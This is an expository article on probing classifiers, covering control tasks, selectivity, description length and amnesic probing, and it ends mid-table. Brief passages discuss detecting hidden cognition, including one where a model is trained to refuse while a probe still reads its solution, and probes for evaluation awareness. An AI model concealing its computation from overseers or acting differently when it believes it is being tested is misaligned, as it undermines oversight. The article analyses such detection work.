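# Probing neural networks for intermediate results: do probes recover what a model computes?

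## What a probe is and what its score can show

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity, called the target, from a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each input). The target might be a word's part of speech, the piece on a square of a game board, or the carry in an addition. The network has already been trained and stays frozen while the probe learns. If the probe predicts the target well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with the target.

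Many probing studies look for intermediate quantities, the values that a natural step-by-step solution passes through. Examples are the carry in 47 + 38, which a language model doesn't print when it answers 85, and the board position in a game, which isn't given to a model trained only on written lists of moves. A probe that recovers such a quantity from the model's activations is sometimes detecting a step that the model uses and a person would recognise. But the probe is also trained, so it may have learned to compute the quantity itself or to read a correlated cue. Even if the model does represent the quantity, that representation may have no effect on its output.

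Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The practice is slightly older. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio worked with image classifiers, and their probes predicted the class of the image, which the network itself had been trained to output. In ResNet-50, a deep network for labelling photographs, the probes' error fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% near the top. That network clearly had a reason to compute the class. This is less clear when researchers probe for a property that the network was not trained to output.

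### From tokens to activations

Most of the networks that researchers now probe for such quantities are transformers, the design behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in a game model, a token can be a move). A lookup table turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. Such a list, at one layer and one position, is an activation. The transformer keeps one for every token position and updates it layer by layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

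h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions by taking, at each position, a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. In a model that predicts the next token, attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the activation at the fifth token can reflect the first five tokens and nothing after them. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each position separately. It computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

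Researchers call the running activation the residual stream because each step adds its output to what is already there. At any layer, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier steps. After the last step, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

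Information about the input therefore tends to persist unless a later step cancels it. A digit's identity can still be in the residual stream many layers up, along with whatever the model has computed from that digit, and a probe at that layer has access to both.

### Training and testing a probe

The experimenter chooses a layer and a position, runs the frozen model on some thousands of inputs, and stores each activation h together with the correct value of the target. A linear probe for a target with K possible values has the form

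p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has K rows, one for each value, and p is the list of predicted probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to make the average of −log p(correct value) as small as possible. This is an easy problem: it is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer has the form

p = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

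Apart from the softmax, this is the same formula as the transformer's own MLP. A nonlinear probe can therefore perform the same kind of step as the model itself, which helps the probe's accuracy but makes its results harder to interpret.

A probe's meaningful score is its accuracy on inputs it was not trained on. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), a study of multi-step arithmetic, used a separate linear probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable, with 10,000 activations for training and 2,000 for testing. The paper says high accuracy at some place suggests that the answer "is already computed" there. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) goes further, saying that a linear probe with accuracy at or near 100% means the model has formed a clear and stable representation of the information at that layer. Both interpretations go beyond what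 was measured, which is how accurately a probe predicts a value from activations it was not trained on.

### Decodable, computed, used

A target is *decodable* if a given kind of probe can predict it from the activations. The probe's score measures this, but doesn't show whether the network or the probe computed the target. A linear probe that chooses among 19 possible answers using activations of 4,096 numbers has 77,824 weights, all trained to predict the target.

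A probe may predict a target because the model's own layers computed it, or because the probe itself learned to compute it from other information in the activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes this ambiguity for probes that predict correct sums: they may have found the sum, or they may have found the two operands and learned to add. Even if the model did compute the target, it may not use the result, since, as Barez and colleagues note, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

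Information is *used* if changing it inside the model changes the model's output in the expected way. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether information is used, because neither training nor testing the probe involves the model's output. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed that decodable information was also used.

### Why the presence of information is no discovery

A transformer computes its activations R from its input S and from nothing else. Whatever R reveals about a target T must therefore have come through S. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality,

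I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No layer can add information about the target. It can only keep it or lose it.

In practice a network need not lose any information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for lists of real numbers if one ignores rounding. One could then, in principle, recover the whole input from the activations, so the inequality becomes an equality.

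When the target is a board or a sum, the input already contains all the information about it, because the moves determine the board and the two numbers determine their sum. The activations contain that information too, and they would even if the network played terribly. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about the task from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. They recommend using the most powerful probe available to measure information, and they regard the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned the task" as a false dichotomy, which it is by their definition. But they also concede that researchers who prefer simple probes usually want to know how easily the information can be extracted, and they leave that notion for others to define.

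Alain and Bengio had made the same point by printing a photograph of a lion next to a page of raw hexadecimal code from an image file. The code holds more information than the photograph, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. A network similarly puts information into a usable form.

Restricting the kind of probe tests the form in which the information is available. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum is enough to recover the target, and the network's own last step is also a weighted sum. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of linear readability means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature.

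### Two digits and their sum

We can write each of two digits, a and b, as a list of ten numbers with a 1 in the digit's place and 0 everywhere else, so 7 becomes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Putting the two lists side by side gives an input of twenty numbers, with no network involved.

Now give every candidate sum k, from 0 to 18, the score

score(k) = 2k(a + b) − k²

This is linear in the input. The value of a is a weighted sum of its ten places, with weights 0 to 9, and so is the value of b. The weight on place i, in either half, is therefore 2ki, and −k² is a constant. Completing the square shows which candidate wins:

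score(k) = (a + b)² − (k − (a + b))²

The first term is the same for every candidate, and the second is zero only when k equals a + b. For 7 and 5, the candidates 11, 12 and 13 score 143, 144 and 143. A linear probe with these weights gives the exact sum for all hundred pairs of digits. A linear probe can also detect the carry, since a + b − 9.5 is positive exactly when the sum is at least 10.

Real models come close to this situation. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), nonlinear probes with 256 hidden units had no clear advantage over linear probes at recovering a number's value. Suppose an activation encodes two numbers, a and b, so that one weighted sum of it gives a and another gives b. Adding the two sets of weights gives a + b. A linear probe for the sum will therefore succeed at any position that holds both values in this form, whether or not the model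 has added them.

The last digit of the sum behaves differently. Any linear score on this input is some number that depends on a, plus some number that depends on b, plus a constant. Let D(a, b) be the score for "last digit 0" minus the score for "last digit 5". It has the same form, u(a) + v(b) + c. The four pairs that one can make from 0 and 5 place these demands on it:

| Pair | Sum | Last digit | D must be |
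|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 0 | positive |
| 0, 5 | 5 | 5 | negative |
| 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | negative |

Adding the first two rows gives D(0, 0) + D(5, 5) = u(0) + u(5) + v(0) + v(5) + 2c, which must be positive. Adding the last two gives the same expression, which must now be negative, so no choice of weights satisfies all four rows. The same contradiction arises for any four pairs that differ by 5 in the same way. The hundred pairs fall into 25 such groups, and a linear probe on the raw digits makes at least one error in each, so it can get at most 75% of last digits right.

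The last digit of the sum contains less information than the sum itself. If all pairs of digits are equally likely, the sum carries about 4.0 bits and its last digit about 3.3. The difficulty in recovering the last digit comes entirely from how the information is represented.

A nonlinear probe can remove the carry with three hidden units. Two of them compute ReLU(a + b − 9) − ReLU(a + b − 10), which equals 1 when there is a carry and 0 otherwise. The third holds a + b, and subtracting ten times the carry from it leaves the last digit. The scoring trick described earlier then picks out that digit. This probe scores 100%, again without any network to probe.

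### If the probe did not do the work, who did?

The strongest argument for probing is that solving a hard problem takes work, and any work the probe did not do must have happened in the model. A commenter on Colognese's post *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* used this reasoning to propose an experiment with the knapsack problem, in which one must choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The experimenter would train a language model to solve the problem, then train it to refuse such requests, and check whether a probe can still read the solution. The commenter acknowledged that the probe might do a small part of the work, for example if a problem needs ten layers and the model supplies nine and the probe the tenth. In an extreme case, a model is given the product of two large primes, and a linear probe reads off the remainder when the smaller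 prime is divided by 3. The model must then have done a great deal of the work towards factoring the number, even if it does not use that remainder.

A probe's success supports the claim that the model computed a result only if that kind of probe could not get the result from the input by itself. This argument is persuasive for factoring, but it fails for adding digits. A probe that computes a weighted sum can do the addition itself, so recovering the sums with 100% accuracy doesn't show that the model added the digits, however hard the task may seem to a person.

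The experimenter therefore has to find out how well the probe could do without the model's computation. The score that a probe can reach from simple features of the input is the *floor*, and the gap between the floor and the best possible score is the *headroom*. For the sum of two digits, in the form above, the floor is 100% and there is no headroom, so no probe result could be evidence that a model computes the sum. For the last digit, a linear probe has at least 25 points of headroom, and if it scores 100% on a model's activations, something between the input and the probe has combined the digits. If the probe has three hidden units, there is no headroom for the last digit either. The knapsack problem probably lies between these cases, because on random examples light and valuable items usually belong to the best set, and a linear probe can pick up that much from the weights and values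 alone.

A probe's success need not depend on anything the network learned. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits while its weights were still random. Test error fell from 8% at the input to 2% on the random layers. Random weighted sums followed by ReLU mix the inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to suit a linear classifier. With enough random units, a linear probe can also fit any labelling of the hundred pairs in the last-digit problem, but only by memorising them, so pairs kept out of training would be a fairer test. Many experimenters therefore train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network and count only the improvement over it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a separate precaution, a substitute target that a probe can only memorise.

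In July 2024 Järviniemi, in *An experiment on hidden cognition*, tried the argument from work with a baseline of this kind. The target was a small decision tree over a user's profile. For example, the answer for an employed man depended on whether he held a doctorate, and the answer for a woman without a premium account depended on her age. Before any fine-tuning on the task, the best linear probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, scored 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Much of that margin could come from gender, which the probes recovered perfectly and which alone would give about 65% by the frequencies Järviniemi lists. Järviniemi then trained the model to include the word "surprise" in its reply whenever the tree gave "true", and the probe reached 100% from layer 13. The rise from 74% to 100% is good evidence that the model had learned to compute the tree.

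Further training removed the behaviour almost completely, but the probe still scored about 90%. Järviniemi acknowledged that it is unclear what 90% corresponds to. At the least, much of the information could still be decoded after it had stopped showing in the behaviour it used to control.

### Changing the activation

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, one has to change it and watch. An intervention is an edit to the activations in the middle of a run. The probe itself suggests where to make the edit. If its weights for a yes-or-no target form the list w, one can delete from the activation h everything that lies along w,

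h̃ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

and let the remaining layers continue from h̃. Alternatively, one can replace that part with the corresponding part from a run on another input, where the target has a different value, and see whether the output moves towards the answer for that other input.

Such tests often find a difference between what a probe reads and what a model relies on. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a test of a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. The experimenters split the model's activations into many small components and ranked them by their weight in the probe and again by their influence on the model's behaviour. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing components that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of components that mattered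 only to the probe flipped it in 6%, and removing random ones flipped it in 1%.

The results of interventions also need careful interpretation. If the output does not change, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. A change in the output can mislead too. In the two-digit example, suppose an activation holds a and b in linear form, and the model adds them three layers later. The probe's direction for the sum combines the weights for a and b, so an edit along it shifts the stored values of both. The later layers then add the altered digits and produce the altered sum the experimenter expected, even though the model had not yet done the addition at the edited layer.

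## Grammar tags: when the probe learns the task itself

A part-of-speech tag gives a word's grammatical role, such as singular noun, past-tense verb or adjective. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, but for some the tag depends on the sentence. For example, "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". A probe can therefore score well by identifying words and memorising their usual tags, regardless of what the network has computed about the sentence.

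In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang measured how much a probe can memorize in this way. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model. ELMo first turns each word into a list of 1,024 numbers that depends only on the word's spelling. Two recurrent layers then add context by reading the sentence word by word in both directions. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences in which each word is labelled with one of 45 grammar tags.

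### A random tag for every word

For the control task, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the real tags are. The word kept that tag everywhere, so if "love" was assigned the adverb tag, it was tagged as an adverb in every sentence. They then trained a new probe of the same design, on the same activations, to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and recall its tag. For words missing from the training sentences, it can only guess.

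Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones. These are the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

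The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and more than 21 points more accurate on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since a probe that can memorise 92.8% of random tags could have memorised many real ones too. But the control only measures what a probe can memorise, so this probe may still have read the real tags from the activations.

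Even the linear probe memorised a lot. It has 46,080 weights, and a few hundred common words make up more than half of ordinary English text, so it can tag much of a text correctly by memorising the tags for those words.

Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on real tags but lowered it by 12 points on the control task. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it made selectivity slightly worse. The number of weights doesn't reliably indicate how much a probe will memorise. The 10-unit probe has fewer than a quarter as many weights as the linear probe, yet it memorised more.

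Hewitt and Liang also probed for a harder target, the word on which each word grammatically depends. In the control, each word was always assigned the same one of three answers, which were itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real target and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was negative. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two similar targets throughout a model's training, and explains that memorising an answer for each word was easier than the real task. Selectivity compares two tasks that may differ in difficulty, so a value of zero has no fixed meaning.

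### Two layers change places

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second, but selectivity is higher for the second layer. The table gives the linear probe's results, with control accuracies calculated from the published selectivities. The untrained network has random recurrent weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

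| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

From the first layer to the second, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on random tags, so the reversal comes entirely from the control. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors, and that probes exploit this. If so, the second layer's 96.6% accuracy depends more on grammar. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a layer can hold both the word and its tag in readable form, and selectivity is lower when the word is easy to read.

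Probes can clearly decode the tags from both layers. The evidence that ELMo's recurrent layers learned to compute them is much weaker, because the first layer scores only 0.9 points higher than the untrained network. Nobody edited ELMo's activations in this experiment, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the tags.

### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues, who see no difference between reading a representation and learning the task, also object to the control itself. It gives each word a single tag, so tagging no longer depends on the sentence. The best solution is then a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why memorising should be penalised, since it is part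 of knowing a language.

In "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while their linear probe correctly labelled it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the nonlinear probe was combining separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the nonlinear probe makes fewer errors overall, so relying on a weaker probe raises the risk of misjudging what the activations contain.

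Their own comparison leaves the tags alone and strips the context from the activations, by replacing each activation with a fixed vector for the word. The gain is the difference in remaining uncertainty,

G = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

where c(R) is the context-free version and H is measured in bits. For English, a tag carries 3.61 bits. The activations of multilingual BERT, an early transformer, left 0.23 bits unexplained, and fastText word vectors left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. Across eleven languages it was positive in only five, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits.

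In theory the gain can't be negative, because BERT's activation determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, even though they kept the best of 50 probes for each estimate. So their measure also depends on how easily a probe can learn from the activations, a notion they had left for others to define.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had rejected. A probe's average loss can be written as

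loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. The loss can be low because the activations are informative or because the probe has learned to predict well from them. Zhu and Rudzicz add that random tags and context-free vectors are nearly equivalent as controls. Their proof treats the random tag as independent of the activation, though a tag fixed for each word can be looked up from the word, which the activation contains. Their experiments are not much help to the claim either. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They regard this as strong agreement because accuracy and loss under a single control correlated about as weakly.

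### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, evaluated probes by the length of a message instead of by accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the tags. The sender can use a probe to compress the tags. A tag to which the probe assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a tag that the probe predicts correctly and confidently takes almost no bits.

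The receiver also needs the probe. In the online version of the code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without one. Both sides then train the same probe on those tags and use it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the whole dataset is through. With K possible tags and t₁ of them in the first portion, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(next portion)

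where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i portions. The message is short if the probe learns accurately from few examples. Another version, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights and then for the tags. Description length therefore measures how much data, or how complex a probe, it takes to extract the target.

For ELMo, the variational code gave these lengths in kilobits:

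| Activations | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 103 | 612 |

Random tags took a longer message to encode than real tags in every case. On the word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the message for the random tags was much longer. The variational method also prunes the probe as it trains. On the model's first layer, it left the probe with hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

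Description length again ranks the first layer above the second, and does so more reliably than accuracy, whose ranking of the two layers changed when Voita and Titov changed the random seed. But if we subtract the description length of the real tags from that of the random tags, by analogy with selectivity, the second layer ranks higher, with a difference of 509 kilobits against 385 for the first. The subtraction is unnecessary if we only want to know how easily a probe can get tags from a layer, but it matters if we suspect that the probe succeeds by recognising words.

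A short description doesn't show that training taught the network anything about tags. In another experiment, on a larger dataset, describing the tags took 483 kilobits from word vectors alone, 209 from ELMo's first layer and 273 from the same layer with random weights. About three quarters of the reduction therefore didn't require trained recurrent layers. The two codes can also rank layers differently. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code gave the random second layer a slightly shorter description than the trained one, while the online code gave the trained layer a clearly shorter one.

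### What the sentence adds to the word

Comparing activations with a baseline can hide what they contribute. Imagine activations that encode only the tags which the word itself leaves uncertain. A probe on them would do worse than a probe on plain word vectors, since most words are unambiguous, although they contain exactly what the word vectors lack. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solved this by giving the probe the baseline B as well as the activation R:

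score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, and the zeros stand in for the missing activation. The activation gets credit only for what it adds.

Hewitt and colleagues argue against Pimentel and colleagues, using an encrypted document to make the same point that Alain and Bengio made with the lion photograph. They conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. Instead, they measure usable information, the uncertainty that the best probe of a chosen kind can remove.

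With ordinary baseline subtraction, ELMo's two layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits on a coarse set of tags. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the first layer's lead. This partly supports the 2019 explanation that the second layer looked worse at grammar than it was because it had lost some information about word identity. But the first layer still led, so the result doesn't support the reversed ranking. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer transformer, tag information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vector faded.

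The method deliberately leaves open which kind of probe to use. Its result also depends on the baseline, which here is the vector of a single word, so the score includes anything the activation adds from neighbouring words. If a network merely copied the previous word into the activation, the score would rise, since a word after "the" is probably a noun or an adjective. For a game board or a sum, the baseline would need to include every simple feature of the input, which amounts to measuring how well a probe does with those features alone.

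### A control that depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe itself can learn a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by giving the same random tags to probes on GPT-2, an early open language model, and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. If the probe alone were responsible, its accuracy should have been the same on both. A nonlinear probe scored 69.6% on the trained model but 45.7% on the reset copy, and a linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. A probe must distinguish the words to memorise a tag for each one, and the trained activations make that easier.

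By contrast, ELMo's untrained version had a higher control accuracy than its trained layers, probably because it kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues reset everything. An "untrained baseline" can therefore be a model with all of its weights reset or only some of them.

Li and colleagues had a further reason to distrust selectivity. Their own method, prompting, uses no separate classifier. It trains a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, that leads GPT-2 to output the tag itself. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of their three methods, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the nonlinear probe and 40.8 for the linear one. But on the random network it got only 13.1% of real tags right, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, while the other two reached 47.9% and 38.8%. They take this as evidence that prompting learns little by itself. They also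 allow that the noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning, in which case the result would be weak evidence about what a prefix can learn on a trained network.

A control is also uninformative if the probe cannot succeed at it. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, justifiably omits control tasks because its training and test words do not overlap, so memorising words cannot help. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports selectivity, using random labels that its probes could predict only at about chance. One layer raised selectivity by 26.70 points and plain accuracy by 26.71, so the control barely changed the result.

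A control is more useful when it is built around a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The control therefore gives each position its own random label. Work on robot programs goes further by changing what the instructions mean.

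### Reading the format of the question

A control task with random labels cannot reveal a cue that correlates with the real labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen test questions in training, therefore requires two controls, a task with random labels and the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the groups.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, 250 questions from each of three test collections. Each collection represented one kind of reasoning: LogiQA for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the collections also differed in topic, wording and layout, and αNLI offered two answers where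 the others offered four, so a probe that only recognised the collection would also have scored 100%.

Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the activations whatever it could predict from the collection, the number of options and the response length. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the whole original result. That conclusion is too strong, because the regression subtracts roughly the average activation for each collection. Each kind of reasoning has its own collection, so this leaves all three kinds with the same average. A linear probe then has almost no way to tell them apart, even if the model does represent the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove a genuine signal, and they leave a test that removes only the number of options and the length for later.

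They also tested whether the model would correct its wrong answers when they pushed activations from one kind of reasoning towards another. It did in 40.0% of cases, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but at most 15 questions are too few to show whether the chosen direction worked better than a random one. The study does establish that the perfect score was not evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, because the labels could not separate the kinds of reasoning from the collections.

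To separate two explanations, an experimenter needs examples for which they predict different labels. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such examples for probes meant to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages. A probe trained this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 94.5% of chat messages rewritten in benchmark format as tests, and it missed every test prompt in conversational form. When Devbunova trained the probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2% and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. The probe could no longer rely on format, but it could still have relied on the source of the text, because every chat message, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT and none of the test prompts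 did.

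## Sentence classifiers: information that is present but not used

In natural language inference, a classifier takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained such classifiers on data in which a chosen grammatical property could not help with the prediction, and then probed for that property.

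One property the researchers tested was tense. From the 392,702 training sentence pairs in MultiNLI, they kept only the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help a classifier choose between answers. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

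The classifiers were small. One added up the word vectors, and three ran a recurrent network over the sentence in both directions. All started from GloVe, a published set of pretrained word vectors. A nonlinear probe with 200 hidden units then predicted the property from the frozen sentence vectors. Words that revealed the property, such as the verb for tense, never appeared in both the probe's training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. The table shows the probe's accuracy, in percent, on one of the recurrent networks. Guessing would give 50%. In the last two columns, the word vectors started at random instead of from GloVe.

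| Property | GloVe, property varied | GloVe, property constant | Random start, property varied | Random start, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant in training made almost no difference to probe accuracy. With GloVe vectors, the largest drop for any classifier and property was 2.6 points. Much of the information was evidently already in the word vectors, and training only on past-tense sentences did nothing to make the network discard it. But the probes also did better than chance with randomly initialized word vectors.

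Ravichander and colleagues reproduced the effect in an artificial task, where the classifier had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they shrank the network, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the task stayed about the same, which suggests that a network with spare capacity encodes information the task doesn't require.

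Ravichander and colleagues used a parser to filter sentences by tense. Its labels matched those of the probing benchmark in 89% of cases, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. They also didn't edit any activations, so we don't know whether the classifiers trained on mixed tenses used tense, and the probe's score would have been about the same either way.

### Removing what a probe can find

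In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the activations and checking how well the model still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed its directions from the activations, as in the one-direction formula given earlier. A new probe can often still detect the property along other directions, so they repeated both steps on the cleaned activations until a new probe did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection because each step projects the activations onto the null space of the probe's weight matrix W, which is the set of activations h for which Wh = 0.

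Any large deletion can harm a model, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's final layer as percentages. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
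| Fine part-of-speech tag | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the roughly 59% that always guessing the most common label would give, yet deleting this information slightly improved word prediction. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, and deleting these had the largest effect on word prediction. This is weak evidence that BERT uses them, because the deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of its activations, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

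Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties. With only six cases, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, so their data cannot rule out a moderate relationship. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that decodable information can go unused, because one clear case is enough to show this.

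BERT's errors suggest that it used the coarse tags. After Elazar and colleagues deleted the tags, BERT predicted "rotate" for a hidden "and", and "final" for a hidden "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times afterwards.

In the table's results, the input included the word BERT had to predict, which explains the 94% accuracy. With the word hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy was about 57% before any deletion. Deleting information about phrase starts and phrase ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Deletions at middle layers had more effect. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries earlier in the network, and they may remain decodable at the top after they are no longer used. A claim that a model doesn't use some information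 has to specify the layer and the kind of input.

The deletion is also incomplete because it targets only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes at later layers recovered most of their usual accuracy. The later layers apparently rebuilt the tags from information the linear probes had missed.

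### Removal that damages something else

A probe may also rely on features that merely correlate with its target, and deleting the probe's directions then deletes those features too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the target's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. To see why, suppose that each activation consists of two numbers, m and p. The model bases its answer on the sign of m and ignores p, which encodes the property we want to delete.

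| Input | m | p | Has the property? | m after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| B | −1 | 3 | yes | −2 |
| C | −1 | −1 | no | 0 |
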